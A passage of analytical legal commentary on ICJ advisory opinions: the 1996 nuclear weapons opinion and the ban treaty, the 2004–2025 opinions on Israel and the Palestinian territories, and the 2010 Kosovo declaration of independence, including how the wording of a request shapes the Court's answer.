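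A Japanese resolution on nuclear disarmament received more support that year, with 147 votes to 5 and 26 abstentions. Its operative paragraphs, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), urge further efforts to reduce and eventually eliminate nuclear weapons but never mention the Court or a duty to conclude negotiations. The twenty-vote difference roughly indicates how much support the Malaysian text loses by including that duty, along with its other demands.

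### From the opinion to the ban treaty

In 1997 groups of lawyers, scientists and doctors, several of them from the World Court Project, published a model nuclear weapons convention to show what the negotiations described in paragraph 2F could produce. The draft welcomed the opinion in its preamble and set out five phases in which states would take weapons off alert, withdraw them from deployment, separate warheads from missiles, disable the warheads and place the nuclear material under international control. Costa Rica circulated the draft at the UN that year and, with Malaysia, submitted a revised version a decade later. Negotiations on it never started, because the plan depended on the nuclear powers taking part.

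Campaigners then turned to a treaty that other states could conclude by themselves. Between March 2013 and December 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, where doctors and disaster experts explained what a detonation would do. In Vienna, the Austrian chair said in summary that no comprehensive rule of law universally prohibited the weapons, much as the Court had found in paragraph 2B. Austria pledged to help "fill the legal gap", and more than a hundred governments joined the pledge. The Court's incomplete answer in 1996 helped the campaign, because a ruling that every use of nuclear weapons was illegal would have made it harder to argue that the law had a gap.

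On 27 October 2016 the UN General Assembly's First Committee voted 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to convene negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban. IPPNW's *UN votes to negotiate nuclear weapons ban* (2026), an activist's account, describes how campaigners divided the UN's members among themselves by region and alphabet and asked each delegate for a meeting. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW).

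The treaty's preamble does not name the Court, but two of its passages clearly come from the opinion. One reaffirms the duty to negotiate in the exact words of paragraph 2F, on which the judges agreed. The other adapts the general finding in paragraph 2E, on which they split. The drafters resolved that split in their own favour by writing that "any use" would be contrary to the law of armed conflict, where the Court had written "generally", and by leaving out the survival clause.

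The treaty had 74 parties and 95 signatories by October 2025, according to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*. None of them has nuclear weapons. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that at their latest conference, the parties agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. The parties can say they have pursued and concluded negotiations. But paragraph 2F describes disarmament "under strict and effective international control", and countries without nuclear weapons cannot achieve that among themselves.

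### In national courts

In 1999, the activists Ellen Moxley, Ulla Røder and Angie Zelter sank equipment from the Trident barge. At their trial in Greenock, they argued that they were trying to prevent a crime under international law. Sheriff Margaret Gimblett, the trial judge, let an expert on international law testify and relied on the 1996 opinion when she told the jury to acquit.

The government could not undo the acquittals, but it asked Scotland's High Court of Justiciary to rule on the legal questions for future cases. The judges accepted in 2001 that customary international law is part of Scots law. They closed off the defence in other ways:

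- The content of international law is for the judge to decide, so defendants cannot call experts to explain it to a jury.
- A defence of necessity requires an immediate danger, which a policy of deterrence in peacetime does not create.
- Nothing in customary law entitles private citizens to damage property because they believe their government is breaking the law.

The last point would defeat most such defences even if Trident were plainly illegal. The case also concerned only the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The duty to negotiate in paragraph 2F does little to help a protester, because sinking a computer does not make a government negotiate. When the Marshall Islands tried to enforce that duty, American federal courts held that Article VI was not directly enforceable before them. The International Court of Justice dismissed parallel cases against Britain, India and Pakistan in 2016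 without deciding whether those countries had breached the duty.

### Did the opinion change anything?

Governments have cited paragraph 2F for three decades, but doing so demands little of them. When Malaysia introduced the 2023 draft resolution, it said the opinion was all the more important because trust between states was declining, and that the draft contained only technical updates since the previous year. The resolution has stayed much the same while the situation it addresses has worsened, so its repetition is evidence of its supporters' persistence more than of the opinion's influence.

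The number of nuclear weapons in the world has fallen by more than half since 1996, to around 12,000, but the end of the Cold War and military judgements about how many warheads were needed explain the pattern of American cuts much better than the court's opinion does. According to declassified US government figures, the American stockpile shrank from 22,217 warheads in 1989 to 11,011 in 1996, before the duty could have had any effect. It then hardly changed for six years and stood at 10,457 in 2002. The next big cuts came under President George W. Bush, whose administration was hostile to most arms control treaties, and by 2023 the stockpile was 3,748.

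Other states have moved in the opposite direction. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. China has more than doubled its arsenal, to about 600 warheads. Britain had planned to cut its stockpile to 180 but in 2021 raised the ceiling to 260. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their forces. In the Japanese resolution of 2025, the Assembly warned of a "rapid and non-transparent" expansion by some of them.

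The case for influence on the TPNW is stronger, because its preamble repeats the Court's words. This shows that the drafters had read the opinion, but not that there would have been no treaty without it. States banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 in much the same way, through humanitarian conferences and determined campaigning, with no advisory opinion and no help from the major military powers. The opinion's most likely contribution was to hold a coalition together when nothing else was happening, by giving it a yearly vote and a legal claim that the nuclear powers could not easily dismiss.

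The Greenock acquittals are one of the few outcomes that can be traced directly to the opinion, because the judge gave the opinion as a reason. Similar evidence about governments would have to come from their own records. A memorandum showing that legal advisers had used paragraph 2F to change a decision on warheads or on joining talks would be convincing. So would statements from some of the 123 governments that voted for negotiations in October 2016 that they had been undecided and voted yes because of the duty to negotiate. British cabinet papers normally become public after twenty years, so those on the 2006 decision to replace Trident are nearly due for release, although governments often withhold nuclear files for longer.

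## The opinions on Israel and the Palestinian territories, 2004–2025

The General Assembly has asked the International Court of Justice three times about Israel's conduct in the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Gaza Strip, which Israel captured in 1967. The judges answered each time, over Israel's objections. In the Western Sahara opinion, they had stressed that their answer would not affect Spain's position at the time. They could not assure Israel of the same, because the questions concerned what its government and army were then doing, in a conflict that was killing civilians on both sides.

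| Opinion | Main findings | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2004 | Israel's barrier in occupied territory is illegal | 14–1 |
| July 2004 | Other states must not recognise the resulting situation or help maintain it | 13–2 |
| July 2024 | Israel's continued presence in the occupied territory is unlawful | 11–4 |
| July 2024 | Israel must stop new settlement activity and evacuate all settlers | 14–1 |
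| July 2024 | Other states must not recognise Israel's unlawful presence or help maintain it | 12–3 |
| October 2025 | Israel must ensure that the population has food, water and other essentials | 11–0 |
| October 2025 | Israel must agree to and facilitate relief, including from the UN | 10–1 |

### The barrier and Israel's refusal to consent

After a wave of suicide bombings in the early 2000s, Israel began building a barrier of fences, ditches, patrol roads and, in places, concrete wall, much of it inside the West Bank. In October 2003 the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution about the barrier. The Assembly then took it up in an emergency session, which it can hold when a veto has blocked the Council. On 8 December it asked the Court what legal consequences followed from building "the wall" in occupied territory. The question did not cover the parts on Israel's own land.

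Israel's written statement dealt mainly with whether the Court should answer at all. Israel argued that the barrier was one part of a wider dispute with the Palestinians about terrorism, borders and settlements. It had never agreed to let a court settle that dispute, and the two sides had repeatedly agreed to negotiate. Israel relied on Eastern Carelia, as South Africa had.

The International Court of Justice replied that the barrier was not only a matter between Israel and the Palestinians. It pointed to the British mandate that the League of Nations had established for Palestine, the General Assembly's 1947 proposal for partition, and the Assembly's 2002 description of the question of Palestine as its "permanent responsibility" until it was resolved. The Assembly also wanted the opinion for its own work. The judges gave much the same answer in 2024, noting that the Assembly had debated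 the question almost every year since 1947.

The history makes this a better case than Western Sahara for treating a dispute as the UN's business, because the conflict, unlike most, began with a UN plan. But the test is easy to meet. On the Court's reasoning, Israel's objection failed if the dispute was not *only* between two sides, even if it was mainly between them. The Court also rejected the objection without giving Israel the reassurance it had given Spain.

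In 2024, Judge Tladi regretted that his colleagues had relied on the UN's special history with Palestine and not on the responsibility of the international community as a whole. The majority did not adopt his approach, which would make the consent objection harder to sustain in disputes that the UN had never taken up, if the duties involved were important enough.

### Evidence that only Israel had

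Judge Buergenthal cast the only vote against answering the 2004 request. In *Declaration of Judge Buergenthal* (2004), he accepted that humanitarian law applied in the territory, that the settlements were illegal, and that any segment of the barrier built to protect them was therefore illegal too. But he objected that the other judges had condemned the whole route inside the territory without examining the attacks on Israel or what each segment contributed to stopping them.

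Israel had similarly argued that nobody could judge the barrier without knowing the security threat and how well the barrier met it, and that Israel alone had much of that information. The International Court of Justice considered the material sufficient. It had a report and a large dossier from the UN Secretary-General, statements from other participants, and Israel's own written statement, which touched on security and came with annexes. Buergenthal replied that the UN dossier barely dealt with the attacks. He complained that his colleagues had said they were "not convinced" of the military need for the route but had not shown why.

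The judges had held that they did not need Israel's consent because advisory proceedings have no parties. He also argued that, by the same reasoning, Israel had no duty to produce evidence, so the judges could not hold its failure to do so against it.

Buergenthal was right about this, but his remedy goes too far. If missing evidence always required the Court to refuse, a government could block any request about its security policy by withholding evidence. The judges could instead have ruled only where the evidence was sufficient, as it was for the segments around settlements, and left the other segments open. *Smoke, Mirrors and Killer Whales*, a commentary on the opinion, warns that the vote counts misrepresent what the judges decided, because Buergenthal voted against findings with which he partly agreed.

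### Self-defence against attacks from occupied territory

Israel told the UN that the barrier was an act of self-defence. Its ambassador argued that if states may use force against terrorists, they may surely use measures that involve no force.

The judges concluded in a few sentences that Article 51 of the UN Charter had "no relevance in this case". They wrote that the article recognises a right of self-defence when one state attacks another, and that Israel did not blame a foreign state for the bombings. The threat also came from territory that Israel controlled, so they considered the situation different from the one addressed by the Security Council's resolutions after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had reaffirmed the right of self-defence while condemning international terrorism.

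Critics disputed both steps. Buergenthal pointed out that Article 51 refers to an armed attack against a UN member and does not say that a state must carry it out. The Council had not limited its 2001 resolutions to attacks by states either. On control, they argued that the attackers came from outside Israel because they crossed the Green Line, the 1949 armistice line that the judges treated as the edge of the occupied territory. Judge Higgins, in a passage quoted in JUSTICE, a Jewish lawyers' magazine, could not see why an occupying power "loses the right to defend its own civilian citizens at home" when attacks come from territory it has not annexed.

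The first criticism is persuasive. Nothing in the text limits self-defence to attacks by states, and the judges offered no argument for reading in that limit. A year later, in a case between Congo and Uganda, they said they did not need to decide whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. JUSTICE takes this as a sign that the Court was open to the argument, though the Court did not withdraw its earlier view. The Court's argument about control is stronger, because an occupying power already has legal powers to keep order and need not invoke self-defence to arrest a bomber in Nablus. But that does not explain why it should lose the right to self-defence altogether.

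The outcome depended less on this passage than the criticism suggests. The judges also considered military necessity and the plea in customary law that a state had no other way to protect an essential interest, and they were not convinced that the route met either standard. Higgins, who voted with the majority, thought nobody had shown this route to be necessary and proportionate. A barrier along the Green Line would also have stood between the bombers and Israeli cities. Israel needed a route deeper inside the West Bank mainly to take in settlements, which even Buergenthal considered illegal.

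### The barrier after 2004

Israel rejected the opinion and continued building the barrier. On 20 July 2004 the Assembly voted 150 to 6, with 10 abstentions, to demand that Israel comply, and every member of the European Union voted in favour. In 2006 the Assembly set up a register in Vienna where Palestinians can record damage caused by the barrier, but the register does not pay compensation.

Israel's Supreme Court did more to change the route. On 30 June 2004, nine days before the opinion, it ruled in the Beit Sourik case that about 30 of the 40 kilometres under review near Jerusalem did too much harm to Palestinian villagers for the security gained. In the Mara'abe case of September 2005, it considered the opinion at length. The Israeli judges said the Hague court's reading of international law deserved full weight, but its conclusion about the whole route did not bind them because the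 Hague court had lacked the facts on security. They then told the government to reconsider the section around the settlement of Alfei Menashe.

This resembled the segment-by-segment review Buergenthal had wanted. The one large difference was that the Israeli judges held the army could protect settlers whether or not the settlements were lawful.

The route planned at the time of the opinion would have put more than 16 percent of the West Bank on the Israeli side, but later revisions reduced this to about 9 percent. By 2022, according to UN figures, Israel had completed about 65 percent of the barrier's planned 713 kilometres, and about 85 percent of the route ran inside the West Bank. Most of the improvement for Palestinians followed from the Israeli rulings, but the opinion probably added some pressure. In August 2004 Israel's attorney general warned the government that the opinion could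 lead to sanctions and urged it to bring the route into line with the Beit Sourik ruling quickly.

### From the barrier to the whole occupation

In December 2022 the Assembly asked a much broader question, about the legal consequences of Israel's "prolonged occupation, settlement and annexation" of the territory and how Israel's policies affected the legal status of the occupation. Israel filed a short written objection and did not attend the hearings.

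The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* (2024) sets out six arguments for refusing to give the opinion, several of which had also been raised in 2004. A newer one was that the question's wording assumed Israel's guilt. The judges agreed that the Assembly had assumed violations, but said they would decide for themselves whether Israel had committed any. They had factual material from more than 50 states and organisations, and thought they needed to establish only the main features of Israel's policies, not the facts of particular incidents.

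That approach avoided some of Buergenthal's difficulty, because the Court did not need secret files to establish that about 465,000 settlers lived in the West Bank and 230,000 in East Jerusalem by 2023, or that Israel applies its domestic law in East Jerusalem. But even some judges in the majority were uneasy. Judge Nolte thought the opinion would have been considerably better if it had visibly engaged with official Israeli sources.

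Vice-President Sebutinde, the only judge to vote against answering, disagreed with the Court on almost every point. She considered the information before it one-sided and the question prejudicial. She also thought the opinion bypassed both the need for Israel's consent and the Oslo Accords of the 1990s, in which Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization had agreed to negotiate on borders, settlements, security and Jerusalem. The three other dissenters, Judges Tomka, Abraham and Aurescu, thought the majority had largely ignored the accords' legal effect.

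The majority reasoned in three steps:

1. Israel designed its settlements, the barrier, its use of natural resources and the extension of its law to remain indefinitely, so it has annexed large parts of the territory.
2. International law forbids acquiring territory by force, and the annexation also denies the Palestinian people their right to self-determination.
3. Because Israel abuses its position as occupier in this way, its presence in the territory is itself unlawful, in addition to the individual policies.

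The judges therefore concluded that Israel must leave the occupied territory "as rapidly as possible", evacuate the settlers and make reparation. They also concluded that other states must not recognise the situation as legal or help to maintain it, and must distinguish between Israel and the occupied territory in their dealings.

### Security and the duty to withdraw

The three dissenters accepted the first two steps in substance, at least for the part of the West Bank under full Israeli control, but rejected the third. They argued that an occupier can behave illegally without its presence becoming illegal, because different rules govern its conduct and its presence. They thought that Israel should end the annexation, but that withdrawing without guarantees would expose it to substantial threats.

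The Court answered the security argument too briefly, given its importance. It held that security concerns cannot override the ban on acquiring territory by force, and that the Oslo Accords do not entitle Israel to annex land or stay there permanently for its security. It did not return to its 2004 claim about attacks by non-state groups.

Judges Nolte and Cleveland supplied the missing reasoning in a joint declaration. They accepted that Israel faced real threats, including numerous attacks from the territory, and that an occupation can begin or continue in self-defence. But they said self-defence can never justify taking land, and a state loses that justification once its presence becomes a means of annexation. This reasoning is firmer than the 2004 passage because it applies whoever the attackers are. It does not fully answer the dissenters, since Israel could in theory give up the settlements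 and keep troops in the Jordan Valley for defence alone. The Court did not have to decide that case in 2024, because the army was protecting an expanding settlement project.

The opinion is weakest on Gaza. Israel had removed its settlers from Gaza in 2005, and the judges did not consider its conduct after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Cleveland observed that they had found no attempt to annex Gaza, and concluded that the finding of an unlawful presence did not apply to the current situation there. The majority's answer, already given in the opinion, was that the territory is a single unit. This explains why Palestinian self-determination extends to Gaza, but it does not identify which rule on the use of force Israel was breaking there.

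Judge Iwasawa wrote that the duty to leave did not require Israel to withdraw all its forces immediately and unconditionally, and Judges Nolte and Cleveland thought the timing could differ from one area to another.

### What governments did with the 2024 opinion

On 18 September 2024 the Assembly voted 124 to 14, with 43 abstentions, to demand that Israel end its unlawful presence within twelve months. It also called on states to stop importing settlement products and to stop supplying weapons where there were reasonable grounds to suspect that Israel might use them in the occupied territory.

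Israel did not withdraw by the deadline. In August 2025 it had approved about 3,400 homes in the E1 area east of Jerusalem, a plan that would nearly cut the West Bank in two, and that December it approved 19 more settlements. In December 2026 Israel still occupied the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

Some other governments did change their policies, and a few gave the opinion as a reason:

- **Ireland.** For years the government had opposed a ban on settlement goods on the ground that EU trade law did not allow it. After the opinion it took new legal advice, decided that a ban on goods was possible, and published a draft bill in June 2025. The trade at stake was tiny, well under €1 million over four years.
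- **Spain.** In September 2025 it adopted a decree that banned imports from the settlements and put an arms embargo into law. The decree cites the opinion. Slovenia had banned settlement imports a month earlier.
- **Norway.** The ethics council of its state pension fund tightened its rules on companies that serve the settlements, citing the opinion. The fund sold its shares in the Israeli telecoms company Bezeq in December 2024.

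The Irish case is the clearest example of influence, because the opinion removed a legal obstacle that the government had named. In other cases the link is weaker. When Britain suspended about 30 of its 350 arms export licences for Israel in September 2024, it relied on its own assessment that Israel might use the equipment to violate humanitarian law in Gaza. France, Britain, Canada and Australia recognised a Palestinian state a year later, mainly to keep a two-state settlement possible. The court had told states not to recognise Israel's claims to the territory, but had not required them to recognise a Palestinian state.

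Judge Kooijmans had foreseen part of the problem in 2004. He voted against only the paragraph on other states' duties, explaining in *Separate Opinion of Judge Kooijmans* that he had trouble seeing what a government was supposed to do in order not to recognise a barrier. In its 2024 opinion, the court gave governments more guidance by telling them to treat trade with the settlements differently from trade with Israel, but it left each of them to decide how far to go. The United States, Israel's main arms supplier, did not change its policy because of the opinion.

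### Relief for Gaza and the ban on UNRWA

On 28 October 2024 the Israeli parliament passed two laws to end cooperation with UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and close its operations in areas that Israel considers its own, including East Jerusalem. Israel said that Hamas had infiltrated the agency. In December the Assembly asked the Court what obligations Israel had towards the UN, other organisations and states that bring aid to the occupied territory. *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Israel's Obligations* (2025), published by AURDIP, a French academic group that supports Palestinian rights, reports that 137 states voted for the request.

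The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of Israel in relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025) records 45 written statements and oral arguments from 39 states. The Court took ten months to give this opinion, less than half the time it later needed for its opinion on the right to strike.

The question was narrower than in 2024. The Assembly had asked only about Israel's obligations, so the judges said they would not decide whether Israel had broken them. That limit also helped them answer a new objection, that an opinion would prejudge South Africa's pending lawsuit accusing Israel of genocide in Gaza. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 22 October 2025* (2025), they held that the lawsuit concerned a different treaty and sufficiently different facts. All eleven judges, including Sebutinde, voted to answer.

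In practice the judges had to decide disputed facts to describe the obligations. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, the 1949 treaty that protects civilians in wartime, an occupier must agree to outside relief if the population lacks supplies. The judges found that Gaza's population lacked them. Israel had let in no aid between 2 March and 18 May 2025, and the private foundation that began distributing food afterwards had not significantly relieved the shortage. They concluded that the UN, acting through UNRWA, was indispensable and that nobody could replace it at short notice.

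The judges also rejected Israel's arguments against UNRWA. The treaty protects only impartial organisations, and they found no evidence that UNRWA had discriminated in distributing aid. The UN had dismissed nine employees over possible involvement in the attack of 7 October, but the judges found that this did not show that the whole agency lacked neutrality. They also found that Israel had not substantiated its claim that a significant part of the staff belonged to Hamas or other terrorist groups.

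The last finding again raises Buergenthal's question about who has to prove what when there are no parties. It is easier to defend than the corresponding finding in 2004 because Israel had made a specific accusation, and the Court had asked Israel for more information and received some. Sebutinde thought the Court had not taken the allegations seriously enough. She argued that Israel could choose how aid reached Gaza and had no duty to use UNRWA.

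The judges addressed security more clearly than in either earlier opinion, holding that it is not a "free-standing exception" to humanitarian law. A government that wants to restrict aid for security reasons must point to a specific rule that allows the restriction, such as the right to inspect shipments, and can never use security to justify suspending all relief.

The Assembly endorsed the opinion on 12 December 2025 by 139 votes to 12, with 19 abstentions, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Resolution Endorsing ICJ Opinion on Israel’s Obligations, Including Cooperation with UNRWA* (2025). Israel rejected the opinion and kept its laws against UNRWA in force. In January 2026, three months after the judges had advised that UN premises in East Jerusalem were inviolable, Israeli crews demolished buildings in the agency's compound there. The opinion would have been binding on Israel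 if the Assembly had requested it under section 30 of the UN immunities convention instead of under its general power.

### Are the opinions one-sided?

Israel objects to the opinions because, it argues, a hostile majority writes the questions, leaves out the Palestinian groups that attack Israelis, and then presents the answers as neutral law. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu dismissed the 2024 opinion by saying that Jews could not be occupiers in their own land. *ICJ’s flawed Advisory Opinion on Israel’s obligations in Gaza* (2025), by the campaign group Christians for Israel, stresses that Israel cut ties with UNRWA after evidence emerged that some of its employees had helped Hamas.

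The American position has hardened. At the hearings in February 2024 the United States urged the judges not to order an immediate and unconditional withdrawal, arguing that any withdrawal had to take account of Israel's security, but it did not defend the settlements. After the opinion it said that the breadth of the ruling would make the conflict harder to resolve. By October 2025 the State Department was calling the new opinion "nakedly politicized" and accusing the judges of excusing UNRWA's links with Hamas.

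The complaint about the questions has some merit, and Cleveland, who usually voted with the majority, partly agreed with it. She regretted in 2024 that the Assembly had asked only about Israel, and in 2025 she wrote that many of the same duties bind Hamas. But she also explained that this does not help Israel's legal position, because the duties are not reciprocal and one side's crimes do not excuse the other's.

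Supporters answer the American argument by saying that there were hardly any negotiations left to damage. President Salam added in 2024 that making withdrawal depend on a deal would give the occupier a veto over its own departure. The record supports their point about negotiations, as the last sustained peace talks had collapsed in 2014. It gives less support to their hope that a clear ruling would move governments to act. After the 2025 opinion, Ammar Hijazi, the Palestinian ambassador quoted by Middle East Eye, said it was up to the international community to ensure that Israel complied, which the judges had already told states to do in 2004. *The ICJ Opinions on Palestine* (2026), from the Palestinian policy network Al-Shabaka, looks to domestic as well as international accountability. The Irish and Norwegian decisions suggest that the domestic route is more promising, since officials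 there could apply the Court's reasoning without waiting for Israel or the Security Council.

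## Kosovo and the wording of the question, 2008–2010

In July 2010 the International Court of Justice advised, by ten votes to four, that Kosovo's declaration of independence from Serbia had not violated international law. The judges did not say whether Kosovo was a state, whether it had a right to secede or whether other governments could lawfully recognise it, because Serbia, which wrote the question, had not asked. The case shows how much an advisory opinion depends on the wording of the request.

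### Serbia's question

Serbia lost control of Kosovo, a province with an ethnic Albanian majority, after NATO's bombing campaign of 1999. That June, in resolution 1244, the Security Council put the territory under UN administration without deciding its future. The UN's Special Representative, who ran the territory, issued a Constitutional Framework that set up the Provisional Institutions of Self-Government, local bodies with limited powers that included an elected Assembly of Kosovo. In 2007 a UN envoy, Martti Ahtisaari, recommended independence under international supervision, but the Council could not agree on it, and further talks between Serbia and Kosovo's leaders failed.

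On 17 February 2008, 109 of the 120 members of Kosovo's Assembly met in Pristina with Kosovo's president and declared independence. Serbia did not regard Kosovo as a state and so could not sue it. Instead, it proposed that the UN General Assembly ask the Court whether "the unilateral declaration of independence by the Provisional Institutions of Self-Government of Kosovo" was "in accordance with international law". *Dissenting opinion of Judge Bennouna* (2010) gives the vote of 8 October 2008 as 77 to 6, with 74 abstentions.

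Serbia had told the Assembly that a vote against the request would deny countries "judicial recourse through the United Nations system". The International Court of Justice replied in *Accordance with International Law of the Unilateral Declaration of Independence* (2010) that advisory opinions are not a form of recourse for states, but, as in the nuclear case, it disregarded the sponsor's motives. The judges voted nine to five to answer. The minority was unusually large, since only one judge had voted against answering in the nuclear case and one in the 2004 case on Israel's barrier. The main objection was that the Security Council, not the Assembly, had been dealing with Kosovo.

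### No rule against declaring independence

The judges called the question "narrow and specific". They observed that when UN bodies wanted to know the legal consequences of an act, as with Namibia and the barrier, their questions expressly asked about them. Serbia's question did not, so the Court saw no need to discuss statehood or recognition.

The judges also contrasted the Kosovo question with one that the Canadian government had put to its Supreme Court in the 1990s, whether international law gave Quebec a right to secede. To answer that, a court has to find a rule that grants the right. The International Court of Justice held that, to decide whether a declaration was "in accordance with" international law, it only had to check whether some rule prohibited it. An act can comply with international law without being the exercise of a right.

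The judges then looked for a prohibition in three places:

- **General international law.** States had often fought declarations of independence over the previous three centuries, but had not treated the declarations themselves as illegal. The principle of territorial integrity applies between states, so it did not bind Kosovo's leaders. The Security Council had condemned declarations in Southern Rhodesia, northern Cyprus and the Bosnian Serb republic, but because of their connection with unlawful force or other grave violations.
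- **Resolution 1244.** It set up a temporary administration and laid down no conditions for Kosovo's final status. Nineteen days later, by contrast, the Council specified that any settlement in Cyprus must preserve a single sovereign state. Resolution 1244 also placed no ban on Kosovo's Albanian leaders, although earlier resolutions had addressed demands to them by name.
- **The Constitutional Framework.** It limited what the Provisional Institutions could do, but the judges concluded that the Provisional Institutions had not issued the declaration.

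### Who declared independence?

That last conclusion contradicted the question, in which the UN General Assembly had attributed the declaration to the Provisional Institutions. The judges said they could not treat the point as settled, because it might affect the answer. They found that the people who met in Pristina had acted as "representatives of the people of Kosovo", outside the UN's interim system. The declaration began "We, the democratically-elected leaders of our people", which was not how the Assembly of Kosovo worded its acts. It was also signed by the president, who was not a member of that assembly. The UN's Special Representative had ruled that earlier moves towards independence were beyond the Assembly of Kosovo's powers, but said nothing this time.

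Vice-President Tomka (2010), in *Declaration of Judge Tomka, Vice President*, called the change "outcome-determinative" and the majority's account a construct made up after the event. Kosovo's prime minister had opened the session by saying he was calling it under the Constitutional Framework. Britain, France, the United States and the UN Secretary-General had all attributed the declaration to the Assembly of Kosovo or the Provisional Institutions. The majority wrote that the original Albanian text did not refer to the Assembly, but Tomka pointed out that the signatories had signed the papyrus original as deputies of the Assembly of Kosovo.

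Britain had also warned Serbia about the wording before the vote in New York. It circulated a note comparing Serbia's title for the agenda item, which mentioned only the declaration "of Kosovo", with the draft question, which named the institutions. Britain asked whether Serbia wanted to focus on the narrower issue of what those institutions had the power to do. Serbia kept both wordings. The judges later cited the agenda title as evidence that the General Assembly had not meant to settle who had issued the declaration.

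The Court was right that it could check a factual claim in the question. It did the same in 2024, when it decided for itself whether Israel had committed the violations that the Assembly had assumed. But Tomka is more convincing on the facts. The majority's main reason was that a declaration meant to end the interim system could not be an act within it. On that reasoning, an institution could hardly ever exceed its powers, because any attempt to do so would count as the act of some other body.

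If the judges had accepted that the declaration came from the institutions named in the question, they would probably have had to find a breach of the Constitutional Framework, which they had already held to be part of the applicable international law. Serbia would have won, but only on the point that a local parliament had overstepped its powers.

### Simma's objection

Judge Simma voted with the majority but thought it had answered the question too narrowly. In *Declaration of Judge Simma* (2010), he argued that "in accordance with" is a broad and neutral phrase, and that the Assembly could easily have asked about a prohibition if that was all it wanted. He thought the Court should also have considered whether international law gave Kosovo's people a right to independence, either through self-determination or through "remedial secession", a disputed right to leave a state that gravely mistreats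 part of its population.

Simma traced the narrow reading to the *Lotus* principle and called it an "old, tired view of international law". It treats everything that is not forbidden as equally lawful, but he saw degrees, from acts the law merely tolerates to acts it considers desirable. He noted that even a clear right to independence would not have changed the Court's answer. He also distinguished deliberate silence in the law from a *non liquet*, where judges cannot tell what the law is.

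Simma is persuasive about the wording, but his broader question would have been much harder to answer. States gave the Court "radically different" views on whether a right of secession exists outside colonies and occupied territories, and most of those that relied on such a right did so only as a fallback. Almost all the states agreed that Serbia had not asked about it. If the judges had addressed the issue, they might well have split as they did over nuclear weapons in 1996. They avoided it and reached a clear majority, but on a point that mattered less to everyone involved.

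### After the opinion

Bennouna had noted that the main governments concerned said in advance that no opinion would change their position on Kosovo, and few did. No wave of recognitions followed, and Kosovo is still not a UN member. Serbia at first wanted the General Assembly to condemn unilateral secession. Under pressure from the European Union, it agreed to a milder text that welcomed the EU's offer to host talks, and the Assembly adopted this text by consensus in September 2010. The talks began in March 2011 and led to a 2013 agreement on how the Serb-majority areas of northern Kosovo would be run. The two sides have yet to carry out much of it.

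Others read more into the opinion than it contained. Crimea's parliament cited it on 11 March 2014 when it declared independence from Ukraine, a week before Russia annexed the peninsula. Russian troops had already taken control of Crimea, so the declaration resembled those the judges had distinguished from Kosovo's because they were linked to the unlawful use of force.

### How far judges can change a question

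The Court had reworded questions before the Kosovo case. The judges listed three situations in which they or their predecessors had done so: when a request was badly formulated, when it was vague, and when it missed the "legal questions really in issue".

That last phrase comes from the International Court of Justice's *Interpretation of the Agreement of 25 March 1951* (1980). Arab governments wanted the World Health Organization to move its regional office out of Alexandria after Egypt made peace with Israel. The WHO asked whether a clause in its agreement with Egypt, which included a two-year notice period, applied to such a move. The judges thought the real issue was what rules governed the move in general, whatever the clause meant. They advised that the WHO and Egypt had to consult in good faith and allow a reasonable time. *Separate Opinion of Judge Lachs* says that the Court had turned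 away from the clause it had been asked about.

In the nuclear case, the English and French texts of the question differed slightly. The French could be read as asking whether states may use nuclear weapons in *every* circumstance, and the answer to that is obviously no. The International Court of Justice did not choose between the two texts, because the aim was clearly to find out whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was legal.

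Bennouna accepted that judges may widen or clarify a question, but argued that they had never before changed one against its purpose. If they could, he warned, a UN body could no longer rely on getting an answer to the question it had asked. The principle is sound but hard to enforce, because the Court rarely admits to rewriting a question. In Kosovo the majority said it saw no reason to reformulate the question, and treated who had issued the declaration of independence as a fact to be established. In the climate case, too, the judges said they were only interpreting the questions. *In a general manner* (Papadaki, 2026) recounts that Judge Yusuf disagreed. He thought the Assembly had wanted to know what the states responsible for climate harm owed to the most vulnerable states, and that his colleagues had replaced this with a question about states in general. Papadaki adds that the line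 between interpreting and reformulating has been inconsistent in practice.

Nobody can appeal the Court's reading of the question, so the other judges' opinions are the main check on it. If the Assembly thinks the judges have misunderstood what it asked, it can only ask again.

### Four ways of asking

Advisory proceedings have no formal burden of proof, but the wording of the question affects which side has to find a rule in its favour and what happens if there isn't one.

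| Wording | Opinion | Who has to show what | Kind of answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "permitted" | Nuclear weapons, 1996 | Taken literally, defenders of the weapons must find a rule allowing them. The Court looked for a ban instead. | Several findings pointing in different directions, with one case left open |
| "in accordance with" | Kosovo, 2010 | Opponents of the act must find a rule against it. | One finding of no violation |
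| "legal consequences" | Israel's barrier, 2004; Chagos, 2019 | The state concerned has to dispel the assumption that it has broken the law. | A finding of illegality, then a list of duties for that state and for others |
| "obligations of States" | Climate, 2025 | Nobody is accused. States that deny a duty must explain why the general rules do not cover them. | A general account of duties, with no state found in breach |

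Asking about the "legal consequences" of an act is the wording hardest on the state concerned, because an act has such consequences mainly if it is illegal. An article in JUSTICE argued that later questions about Israel, as worded, would keep the Court from fully analysing the facts and the law, and that the Court should consider rewriting them. The Assembly partly avoided this problem in the Chagos request by first asking whether Britain had lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius, and only then asking about consequences.

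The climate request combined two of these wordings, "obligations" and "legal consequences". According to Papadaki, the judges' broad reading shifted the opinion from the responsibility of particular groups of states towards general statements. For instance, they declined to fix the period the opinion covered, because that would matter only when assessing a particular state's responsibility. Yusuf complained of a "scholarly dissertation", but Papadaki thinks the generality has made the opinion easier to build on.

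### The nuclear question, asked differently

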